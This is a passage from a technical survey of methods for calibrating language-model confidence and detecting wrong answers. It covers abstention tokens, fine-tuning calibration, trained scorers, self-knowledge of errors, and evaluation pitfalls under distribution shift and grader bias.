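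Labels can also come from disagreement among the model's own answers. One version of R-Tuning gives the "unsure" label to the half of the training questions with the most varied answers. Its average precision was higher than that of the version based on grades in eight of twelve comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* uses semantic entropy in a similar way, and reports that this matches or beats earlier abstention training on short and long answers. Like PINOSE's labels, both approaches treat errors that the model repeats consistently as certain.

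#### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a new token for ignorance to the model's vocabulary and continue its training on ordinary text, with no questions or graded answers. Whenever the most probable token is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right),$$

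where $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest probability given to any token. If the text continues with "Canberra", and the model gives 0.2 to "Canberra" and 0.5 to "Sydney", then $\lambda$ is 0.3. The training target becomes 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for the new token. Because $\lambda$ can't exceed one half, the new token never becomes a better target than the correct one. When the model's top token is right, an extra penalty discourages it from giving the new token any probability.

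After fine-tuning, the share of Mistral-7B's attempted answers on TriviaQA that were right rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and the model still answered 52.0% of all the questions correctly. It now said it didn't know in many cases where it had been wrong, with almost no drop in the number of right answers. The drop was larger on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Out of every 1,000 questions, the original model would get 355 right and 645 wrong. The fine-tuned model would get 205 right and about 57 wrong, and decline the rest, so it would avoid nearly 590 errors but lose 150 right answers.

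An untrained rule based on semantic entropy, which declined to answer unless most sampled answers agreed in meaning, got almost the same number of right answers on both sets, but it made more errors and had to sample repeatedly for every question. The training failed on the two smallest models tested (70 and 160 million parameters), which stopped giving many of their correct answers.

#### What a refusal leaves out

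If a model refuses to answer instead of stating its confidence, the reader doesn't learn how likely its answer was to be right. Suppose one answer has a 0.75 chance of being right and another a 0.10 chance, and the model declines both questions. A reviewer with time for only one of them can't tell which needs more attention, and doesn't see the answer that was probably right.

The decision also rests on an assumption about how bad an error is compared with a review. A user for whom an error is three times as bad as a review should accept the answer with a stated probability of 0.75, while one for whom it is five times as bad should check it. A stated probability lets each user apply their own cutoff, but training the model to refuse builds one cutoff into the weights, and changing it may take another round of training.

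A user with access to token probabilities can recover some of this information from the probability of "sure" or of the new token. Zhang, Diao and colleagues did this to compute average precision, though they list the two-valued wording as a limitation. If a hosted model hides its token probabilities, the user sees only the refusal.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows

Most fine-tuning is done for purposes other than improving calibration. A company might train a model on its own medical or legal questions to improve the answers, and damage its calibration as a side effect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace part of the damage to training examples that the model could already answer.

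In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions from OpenBookQA, using training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model already knew. Calibration was generally worse when the share of known facts was higher, both on OpenBookQA and on other benchmarks. On known facts, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% even on wrong answers. This happens because the usual training loss keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training continues to increase confidence after accuracy has leveled off. On unknown facts, accuracy and confidence rose together.

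Removing the known examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. Deleting a quarter of them improved it on ARC's science questions but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Training mainly on unfamiliar facts can also encourage hallucination, as Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024.

Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, keeps all the examples and changes the loss only for those the model already knows. It counts an example as known if the model gives the correct answer a probability above a threshold, which CogCalib updates as the model learns. For these examples, it adds a term to the loss that holds confidence down. One choice is label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the right answer slightly below 1.

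With label smoothing, ECE on OpenBookQA was 2.5%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.9% after temperature scaling. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. On psychology questions from MMLU, a larger change of subject, ECE was 14.8% with CogCalib and 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. An error of nearly 15% would still mislead anyone who took the scores as probabilities. The experiments covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how serious the problem is for today's largest models, which already know far more of what a company might teach them.

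### Changes in accuracy and the cost of a new model

Training for confidence can also make a model worse at answering, especially outside the subjects it was trained on. Before training a model with RLCR on mathematics, Damani and colleagues had it imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. On new benchmarks, the resulting model had the best calibration of the models compared, with an ECE of 0.18. But its accuracy there was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the imitation stage and 47.8% for the original model. They suggest that the imitation stage may have made the model forget some of its earlier training.

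The loss of accuracy can be even larger. In the experiments by Finlay and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 54.0% of GPQA questions correctly before training for confidence and 42.8% after RLCR. With CALIBER it reached 58.0%, close to the 59.9% of a model trained only for correctness. RLCR cut ECE from 0.248 to 0.130, so a user who looked only at ECE might have missed that the model was making about a quarter more mistakes. Anyone testing a fine-tuned model therefore has to compare its accuracy with the original's on the new subjects as well as the old ones.

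The work also has to be repeated for each new model. A LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, and the confidence it produces reflects what that model can and can't answer. A successor may correctly name the capitals that its predecessor confused and make new mistakes elsewhere. The questions and the grading program can be reused, but the new model has to generate its own answers, which came to 640,000 in the HotpotQA run. With a hosted model, the provider decides when this becomes necessary, as OpenAI has done for the GPT-4.1 mini that Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned. Later fine-tuning of the same model for another purpose can also undo the calibration, so users need to test the stated confidence again after every such change.

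## Choosing between a separate calibrator and fine-tuning

A separate calibrator and a fine-tuned model both learn from graded answers. The choice between them depends partly on how much the score improves when training can change the answering model's weights, and on whether a model judges its own answers better than another model would. Kapoor and colleagues tested the first point by training a probe and two kinds of adapter on the same models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested the second by training language models to score each other's answers.

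### A probe and two adapters on the same models

Kapoor's team used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each, six models in all. They graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 benchmarks and held back 2,000 of them to fit a temperature. They then trained three scorers for each model:

- **Probe:** a small network that reads the last layer's hidden states.
- **LoRA:** the same network, plus a low-rank adapter that lets training change the hidden states too.
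- **LoRA with a prompt:** the model reads a question asking whether the answer is correct, and an adapter trains it to reply "i" for no or "ii" for yes. The score is the probability of "ii".

The two adapters fall between a separate calibrator and ordinary fine-tuning, because the operator leaves them off while the model writes its answers and switches them on only to score those answers. This requires a second pass through the model and a switch between two sets of weights. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that does both jobs, but they expect it to be hard to train, because the right labels would change as the model's answers changed.

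On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the probe alone beat the untrained methods. On the open-ended version, good results required an adapter, and the adapter with a prompt did best. Drawing ten samples gave good calibration there but ranked the answers poorly. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained scorers, but its calibration was poor even after temperature scaling.

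#### Keeping the adapter close to the original model

An adapter with thousands of graded answers to fit can drift far from the model it started as. To limit this, the training objective included a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over the next token, $q$ is the adapted model's and $m$ is the average of the two, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

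$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical. The paper's results table labels it "KL", but the appendix says that neither direction of the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence worked well enough.

On average across the six models, the penalty cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Without the penalty, the adapter ranked answers nearly as well, but its scores were on the wrong scale. Anyone who trains a scoring adapter without such a penalty should check its calibration before discarding it, because rescaling the scores might correct much of the calibration error.

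#### How many graded answers it takes

The team also trained on smaller sets, down to 200 graded answers. Training on about 1,000 was enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Results kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. At one answer a minute, grading 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours and grading 5,000 takes about 83, so the first 1,000 are the best use of a grader's time.

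Kapoor and colleagues avoided most of that labour by having GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each open-ended answer with the reference answer. Across five MMLU subjects, its estimate of the model's accuracy differed from a human grader's by 8.7 percentage points on average. Estimates were off by 16.8 points when made by searching each answer for the reference string, and by 4.5 points when GPT-4 did the grading. These differences understate the number of wrong labels, because a right answer marked wrong can cancel a wrong answer marked right. Some of the remaining calibration error of 10.8% may therefore come from the grader.

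#### Changing the format and the task

A scorer trained on multiple-choice questions may later have to score open answers. After training on multiple choice, the adapter with a prompt scored open answers almost as well as an adapter trained on them, and better than a probe trained on them. The probe transferred poorly from multiple choice to open answers. Transfer in the other direction was easier.

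The training questions included no programming, so the team also tried the scorers on 62 easy problems from the coding site LeetCode. The table compares the original model's P(True) with the adapter's scores.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, P(True) | ECE, adapter | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
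| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The adapter improved the ranking for all three models but improved calibration for only one. LLaMA-2 solved just two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC depends on where those two solutions fell in the ranking. The Mistral results are based on 17 and 13 correct solutions, which is still few.

The team also gave the models questions with no known answer. The adapter assigned these questions lower confidence than P(True) did, although it was trained only on questions with known answers.

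#### Whether people use the score

In one study, 181 participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct and saw a confidence score beside each of its answers. When the score came from a trained scorer, participants followed the model more often at high confidence and less often at low confidence. They mostly ignored scores drawn at random. P(True) gave them little information because its values clustered together. Better scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could also judge the model's reliability without the score. Users rarely get such feedback in practice, so the score might matter more to them.

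### Whether a model has private information about its errors

One of Kapoor's results supports using a separate scorer. A trained Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B could. In both Kapoor's work and the comparison by Zollo's group, classifiers built on general-purpose sentence vectors did about as well as probes on the model's own hidden states.

These results would be surprising if the answering model had privileged knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that another model can't get from the question and answer. Such knowledge is plausible because a model may either recall that Canberra is the capital of Australia or guess it, and the two could leave different traces in its hidden states even though the text is the same. If those traces were strong, the answering model would be best at judging its own answers, and a user would have good reason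 to want access to its internals.

#### What a scorer can learn from the question

Like APRICOT, other scorers can do well just by learning which topics a model tends to get wrong. To test how well this works, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original grades. An adapter trained on this data could learn only how often the model failed on each kind of question. It still did about as well as a probe, though clearly worse than an adapter trained on the real answers.

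Any other model can learn the same pattern from the same grades. A test of privileged knowledge therefore has to compare the answering model with a second model trained on identical grades. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets the stricter condition that the second model be nearly identical to the first. Otherwise, the first model may predict itself better than the second model can merely because their training data differed.

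#### Two models trained on each other's records

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, came close to meeting that condition. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, and trained each to predict P(IK), the chance that it would answer a trivia question correctly. They then compared the scores on questions that only one model got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those only B did. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. The scores therefore depended on the particular model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

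In a second experiment, Kadavath's team trained models A and B to predict each other's success as well as their own. The two models predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for A. The team called the results mixed but encouraging.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Those two figures say little by themselves, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a scorer that always predicted success would match them. AUROC is more informative:

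| Scorer | Llama, question only | Qwen, question only | Llama, answer shown | Qwen, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Qwen is the better scorer in every column, so comparing scores within one column mixes self-knowledge with general ability. Averaging over both models removes the difference in ability. Let $a_{ij}$ be the AUROC of scorer $i$ on the answers of model $j$. The average advantage of scoring oneself is

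$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{LL} + a_{QQ}) - (a_{QL} + a_{LQ})\bigr].$$

For the question-only test this gives (0.747 + 0.763 − 0.753 − 0.732) / 2, or about 0.013. The value for Kadavath's two models is also 0.013. With about 3,500 test questions, each of Xiao's AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.009, so their result alone could be due to chance. Two pairs of smaller models in their appendix give 0.009 and 0.005. All four values are positive, which is weak evidence of a little privileged knowledge, but an advantage of 0.01 would hardly matter to a user.

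When the scorers can see the answer, the advantage becomes a disadvantage of 0.017. Qwen ranked Llama's answers far better than Llama did, by 0.087. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects in MMLU, where it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly. Another reason may be that a model usually writes an answer it already rates as plausible, so asking it again adds little, while another model has different knowledge. Tan's group used a second model to catch errors that the first makes consistently.

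The 2022 paper by Kadavath's team warns that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, and it reports that answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kapoor and colleagues attribute to the team the view that models are strongest when they evaluate their own output, but the paper is closer to the opposite view. Xiao's results without training partly support the 2022 paper. P(True) from Gemma3-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 on its own answers and between 0.633 and 0.736 on those of four other models, but Mistral-7B did best on its own answers.

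#### Questions on which two models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like Xiao's can hide privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, did so on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on a second model's hidden states can therefore predict whether that model will succeed, and the same prediction is usually right for the first model.

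The researchers trained probes on each model's hidden states after it had read the question but before it wrote an answer. On full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over the other model's. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In this test, a model's own hidden states worked better for factual questions. In a version that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034 on TriviaQA. A model's own hidden states had no advantage on the MATH problems.

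The difference between subjects makes sense if the private signal comes from recalling facts. The obscure facts a model retains depend on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be judged from the problem itself. The advantage was also absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, where, according to previous research, models recall facts.

However, selecting questions this way probably exaggerates the advantage. Whenever the first model fails on one of these questions, the second has succeeded, so a probe that had learned to detect the second model's success would wrongly predict that the first had succeeded too. The gap still shows that the two models' hidden states contain different information, because otherwise both probes would do equally well. But a user can't pick out these questions without knowing the correct answers, so the full test sets are a better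 guide to how useful the private signal would be.

#### Hidden states after the answer has begun

Ashuach's probes use only the question, so they could miss information that appears as the model writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this with a probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of a response, before the model has stated an answer. On 412 responses, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text. A fine-tuned language model given the text did better than the word-frequency classifier, and the paper concludes that hidden states do not outperform every text-based classifier when comparing answers to different questions. The hidden states did still contain information useful for choosing between two answers to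 the same question. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so all these figures are uncertain.

Evidence that models can predict their own behaviour doesn't show that they can tell when their answers are wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its behaviour help predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations do. But a model can predict that it will answer "Sydney" without having any sign that "Sydney" is wrong. The evidence about behaviour is also disputed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple probe on the model's input vectors does as well as the model itself in the tests it examines, which suggests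 that success on those tests may not require access to the model's internal states.

If privileged knowledge raises AUROC by about 0.01 and a more knowledgeable scorer raises it by up to 0.09, a user should choose the scorer for its ability. Xiao and colleagues trained one scorer for several models at once.

### One scorer for eight models

The researchers collected free-form answers to MMLU questions from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and had a judge model grade them against the reference answers. They then trained Qwen3-8B to reply "yes" if an answer was correct, given the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. The score is the probability of "yes". For comparison, they trained other copies of Qwen3-8B, each on about 10,000 graded answers from a single model.

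The table also includes two methods that prompt the larger Qwen3-32B for its confidence, without any training. In one, the prompt includes the five most similar questions from the answering model's record, with the answers and their grades.

| Scorer | AUROC, Llama3.1-8B | ECE, Llama3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma3-27B | ECE, Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
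| Qwen3-32B, stated confidence | 0.833 | 0.161 | 0.725 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-32B with five graded examples | 0.862 | 0.103 | 0.796 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on one model's record | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

The paper doesn't make clear which model produced the P(True) scores. The 0.807 for Llama3.1-8B probably comes from Qwen3-8B, because another table gives 0.819 for Qwen3-8B on Llama's answers and 0.717 for Llama on its own answers. If so, an operator who used Llama to score its own answers would start from a lower baseline.

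Training on all eight records improved AUROC for all eight answering models, by 0.041 on average. Adding the other models' records helped Qwen3-8B even when it judged its own answers. Its AUROC was 0.835 when it was trained only on its own record and 0.867 when it was trained on all eight.

Part of this advantage comes from the amount of training. The shared scorer trained on eight times as many examples as each single-model scorer, since it replaced all eight. When Xiao and colleagues let both kinds train until they stopped improving, AUROC for Llama3.1-8B was 0.894 with one record and 0.912 with eight, which narrowed the gap from 0.033 to 0.018. It therefore makes sense for a user with only one record to make more than one pass through it while monitoring ECE. In a separate test, batch size also affected calibration. ECE was 0.025 with batches of 16, but 0.146 with batches of one and 0.102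 with batches of 128.

#### What the scorer learns

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to test which ones the predictions depend on. For Llama3.1-8B, a single-model scorer had an AUROC of 0.735 when given only the question, 0.810 when also given the letter of the chosen option, and 0.857 when given the full written answer. The wording of an answer therefore helps predict whether it is correct, even when the chosen option is already known.

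Removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, in a version of the shared scorer that was otherwise given only the question and the answer letter. Most of what the scorer learned applies to language models in general, which suggests that it should also work on a model it wasn't trained on.

Results on two models left out of training support this. On answers from Phi-3-mini, the shared scorer had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017, while a scorer trained on Phi-3-mini's own record had 0.853 and 0.026. On Qwen3-32B, the two scorers had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.877 and 0.876. This is useful for anyone whose provider often replaces its models. But the evidence covers only two models on one benchmark, and neither model was much more capable than those in the training set.

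#### A new set of questions

The shared scorer transfers less well to new questions than to new models. When trained on MMLU answers and tested on TriviaQA answers, it had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.105. A scorer trained on TriviaQA had nearly the same AUROC (0.895) but a lower ECE (0.023).

The ranking was intact, so rescaling was enough to repair the scores. Xiao and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from score to accuracy on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, and ECE fell to 0.031. Training a new scorer on TriviaQA took about 10,000 graded answers and gave almost the same result. Someone who already has a scorer for one subject should therefore try rescaling its scores for a new subject before grading thousands of answers to train another scorer.

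Training on both sets of questions together improved the ranking on each. But for Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers, ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.046, so rescaling for each subject can still help even when the scorer was trained on all of them.

### Practical costs

Sampling is the only option in the table below that works without graded answers, but it requires generating and comparing new samples for every question. Checking every pair among ten samples takes 45 comparisons, but checking each sample only against the answer being evaluated, as Kapoor and colleagues did, takes ten.

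Trained scorers need most of their compute up front. Kapoor's team trained a scoring adapter in one to three GPU-days on four Nvidia RTX 8000 cards. Once trained, Xiao's shared scorer took about 0.125 seconds per answer. Qwen3-32B with graded examples in its prompt took about 2.6 seconds per answer, or roughly two and a half hours for the 3,511 test answers. According to the paper, that is already more than it takes to train a scorer for one model. Prompting with examples makes sense mainly for small volumes of questions or for users who can't train a scorer. It also requires a capable model, since Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the same examples.

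The number of graded answers for fine-tuning a model to state its confidence comes from the RLCR run on HotpotQA. Supervised methods such as R-Tuning need far fewer. In the table, "text" means the question and the finished answer.

| Option | Graded answers | Training compute | Extra work per answer | Access | Effect on the answering model | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | None, except to set a cutoff | None | 10 samples and 10 to 45 comparisons | Text | None | Check the cutoff |
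| Rescaled score | A few hundred | Negligible | Only what the original score needs | The original score | None | Grade a few hundred new answers and refit |
| Graded examples in a prompt | A searchable record, about 10,000 in Xiao's test | None | 1 long call to a capable model | Text | None | Build a new record |
| Probe | 400 to 5,000 | Small | Almost none if the operator saves the hidden states | Hidden states | None | Grade new answers and train a new probe |
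| Separate scorer | About 10,000 per answering model | Under 2.5 hours for one model, by Xiao's comparison | 1 pass through the scorer | Text | None | Try the old scorer, then rescale it if needed |
| Scoring adapter | 1,000 to 20,000 | 1 to 3 GPU-days | 1 pass with the adapter on | Weights | None while the adapter is off | Grade new answers and retrain |
| Fine-tuning to state confidence | Up to 640,000, graded by a program | Highest, since the model writes many answers during training | No extra call, but a longer response | Weights or a training service | Answers can get better or worse | Repeat the training and test accuracy again |

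## Testing on questions unlike the training questions

Trained detectors usually do best on questions from the same collections as their training data, but users' questions rarely come from those collections. When a detector trained on trivia has to score answers about tax law, two things can go wrong, and only one is easy to fix.

### A shifted scale and a lost ranking

Suppose two detectors trained on trivia each score half of a batch of tax answers at 0.9 and the other half at 0.7. Overall, 45% of the answers are right.

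| | Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.7 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Detector B | 45% | 45% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two detectors have the same ECE. Only the scale of detector A's scores has shifted. Refitting them on a few hundred graded tax answers would change 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.3, and the user could still use the scores to decide which answers to check first. Detector B's scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so refitting would give every tax answer the same score, 0.45.

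Xiao's shared scorer behaved like detector A when moved from exam questions to trivia. Many real cases fall in between, as P(IK) did on new tasks. AUROC alone can distinguish these cases, while ECE alone can't, but AUROC doesn't show that the scores have become too high, which a user who applies a fixed cutoff needs to know.

### When familiar and new questions arrive together

A shifted scale can also make the ranking worse when a user mixes old and new subjects. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this with BERT, an early language model that they trained to pick answers out of Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in five other datasets. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of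 the time elsewhere, so a mixed list would rank these answers equally despite their different accuracy.

A formula shows how much this matters. Let $u_a$ be the share of all right answers that come from dataset $a$, $v_b$ the share of all wrong answers that come from dataset $b$, and $A_{ab}$ the chance that a right answer from $a$ outscores a wrong answer from $b$. The AUROC of the mixture is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_a \sum_b u_a\, v_b\, A_{ab}.$$

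The terms with $a = b$ contain each dataset's ordinary AUROC. The other terms depend on whether the scores mean the same thing in both datasets.

To improve those comparisons, Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. It used BERT's five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of its graded training examples came from SQuAD and half from a second dataset, and the test mixed SQuAD with a third dataset. The table gives the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers right, averaged over all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets from the five others.

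| Source of the score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the improvement at 80% accuracy came from having a calibrator at all. Replacing half of its SQuAD examples with examples from another dataset added 2.4 points, even though the test questions came from a third dataset. The gain was larger when the second and third datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped most with each other's questions, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts.

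The calibrator had almost no advantage over BERT's own probability on tests made up entirely of SQuAD questions or entirely of new questions, so its gain came mainly from comparing answers across datasets. Passage length was one of its most useful inputs, partly because it differs so much between datasets that it indicates where a question came from. The experiment used a small model that could only copy text from a passage, so gains of this size may not hold for current models, but the formula for mixtures applies to any score.

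### Detectors that recognize the task

A detector can also look better than it is if it can tell where a question came from. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found this problem on RAGTruth, a benchmark of 17,790 responses that six language models wrote from supplied material. The responses answer questions, summarize news articles or turn structured records into prose. Human annotators marked the parts that the material did not support.

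RAGTruth tests whether a response is faithful to a supplied text, not whether it is factually correct. In one example, Llama-2-7B described an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara as having free WiFi, although the record it received listed WiFi as "no".

The share of hallucinated responses varied widely between the three tasks. The published results for Llama-2-7B imply a test set of 150 responses per task, of which 123 contained hallucinations in the data-to-text task, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarization. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 others (12.1%). For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is halfway between the share of errors it catches and the share of good answers it leaves alone, so the rule scores

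$$\frac{0.544 + (1 - 0.121)}{2} = 0.712.$$

That is close to the published detectors' scores. SAPLMA, the early probe on hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.704, and two versions of the ReDeEP method had 0.733 and 0.746. ReDeEP combines a measure of how much the model attends to the supplied text with a measure of how much its other internal layers change the hidden states, without a trained classifier.

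Most of ReDeEP's apparent success comes from ranking responses from one task above those from another. Only about 27% of the pairs of good and hallucinated responses in this test set come from the same task. ReDeEP's AUROC within the three tasks was 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, which gives a weighted average of 0.55 for those pairs. Its overall AUROC was 0.73, so the mixture formula implies that it scored about 0.80 on pairs from different tasks.

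A detector that uses this cue could still catch many errors by flagging answers from the worst task, if a company's traffic always contained the same three tasks in the same proportions. But the cue can't show which restaurant descriptions to check, and it stops working when the tasks change.

#### Moving the probes to another dataset

Dubanowska's team also trained simple classifiers on Llama-2-7B's hidden states and tested them on SQuAD. Logistic regression fell from an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD, a random forest from 0.70 to 0.50, and SAPLMA from 0.75 to 0.55. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.69, so the hidden states did contain some information about errors on those questions.

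The starting figure of 0.80 overstates how far the classifier's score could fall, because logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within RAGTruth's separate tasks. The team also reported transfer for the layer that did best on the three tasks combined, which may have favored a layer from which the task is easy to identify. In a separate test, a classifier on the last layer identified data-to-text prompts perfectly.

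Classifiers transferred no better between tasks within RAGTruth. Logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. SAPLMA did better in one case, scoring 0.65 on data-to-text responses after training on summaries, but that test contained only 27 responses without hallucinations.

A method without a trained classifier can fail in the same way if its settings are tuned to a particular dataset. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Dolly, another set of answers written from supplied text, when its settings were chosen on Dolly, but 0.50 when they were chosen on RAGTruth. Using Dolly settings on RAGTruth lowered its score there by only 0.03.

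Moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD changed the subject, the response format and the grading. The probes were trained on long responses, such as restaurant descriptions, in which people had marked unsupported passages. They were then tested on short answers that Llama-3-70B had compared with a reference. Their fall to chance is strong evidence against using them on a new task without testing them first, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

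### How the grader can favor a detector

Even on familiar questions, the grading method can change which detector appears best. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish grading errors unrelated to the detector's score from errors that depend on a factor that also affects the score.

Unrelated errors make all detectors look worse without changing their order. Let $A$ be a detector's true AUROC, $a$ the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $b$ the share graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to the score, the measured AUROC is

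$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.80$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.725 and one of 0.70 as 0.65. By this formula, the estimate is biased towards 0.5, although Santilli and colleagues call such an estimate noisy but unbiased. The better detector still ranks first.

Answer length can produce the more harmful kind of error. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference. The sequence has to be in the same order but may have gaps. Let $P$ be the share of the answer's words in that sequence and $R$ the share of the reference's words. The usual score is

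$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the reference is "Canberra", the one-word answer "Canberra" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has $P = 1/6$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.29. With a common passing mark of 0.3, the program grades this correct answer as wrong. Longer answers also tend to have a lower product of token probabilities, so a detector that uses this product would seem to have caught an error.

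Santilli's team tested eight detection methods with seven graders, on four datasets and four models, and compared the graders with human judgments of 450 answers. Changing the grader changed how the detection methods ranked. Using answer length as the score did fairly well when the grader compared words or sentence vectors, but ranked last when the grader was a language model. Language-model graders agreed best with the human annotators.

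*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the grading method can change AUROC. On Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L grading and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Semantic entropy fell only from 0.836 to 0.729, so it scored higher than perplexity under the second grader. The paper reports perplexity's drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure, but relative to the original 0.852 the drop is 31%.

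Detectors sometimes score lower with ROUGE-L than with a model judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, switching from ROUGE-L to the model judge raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789 and that of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. Subtracting a fixed amount from old ROUGE-L results therefore won't correct them.

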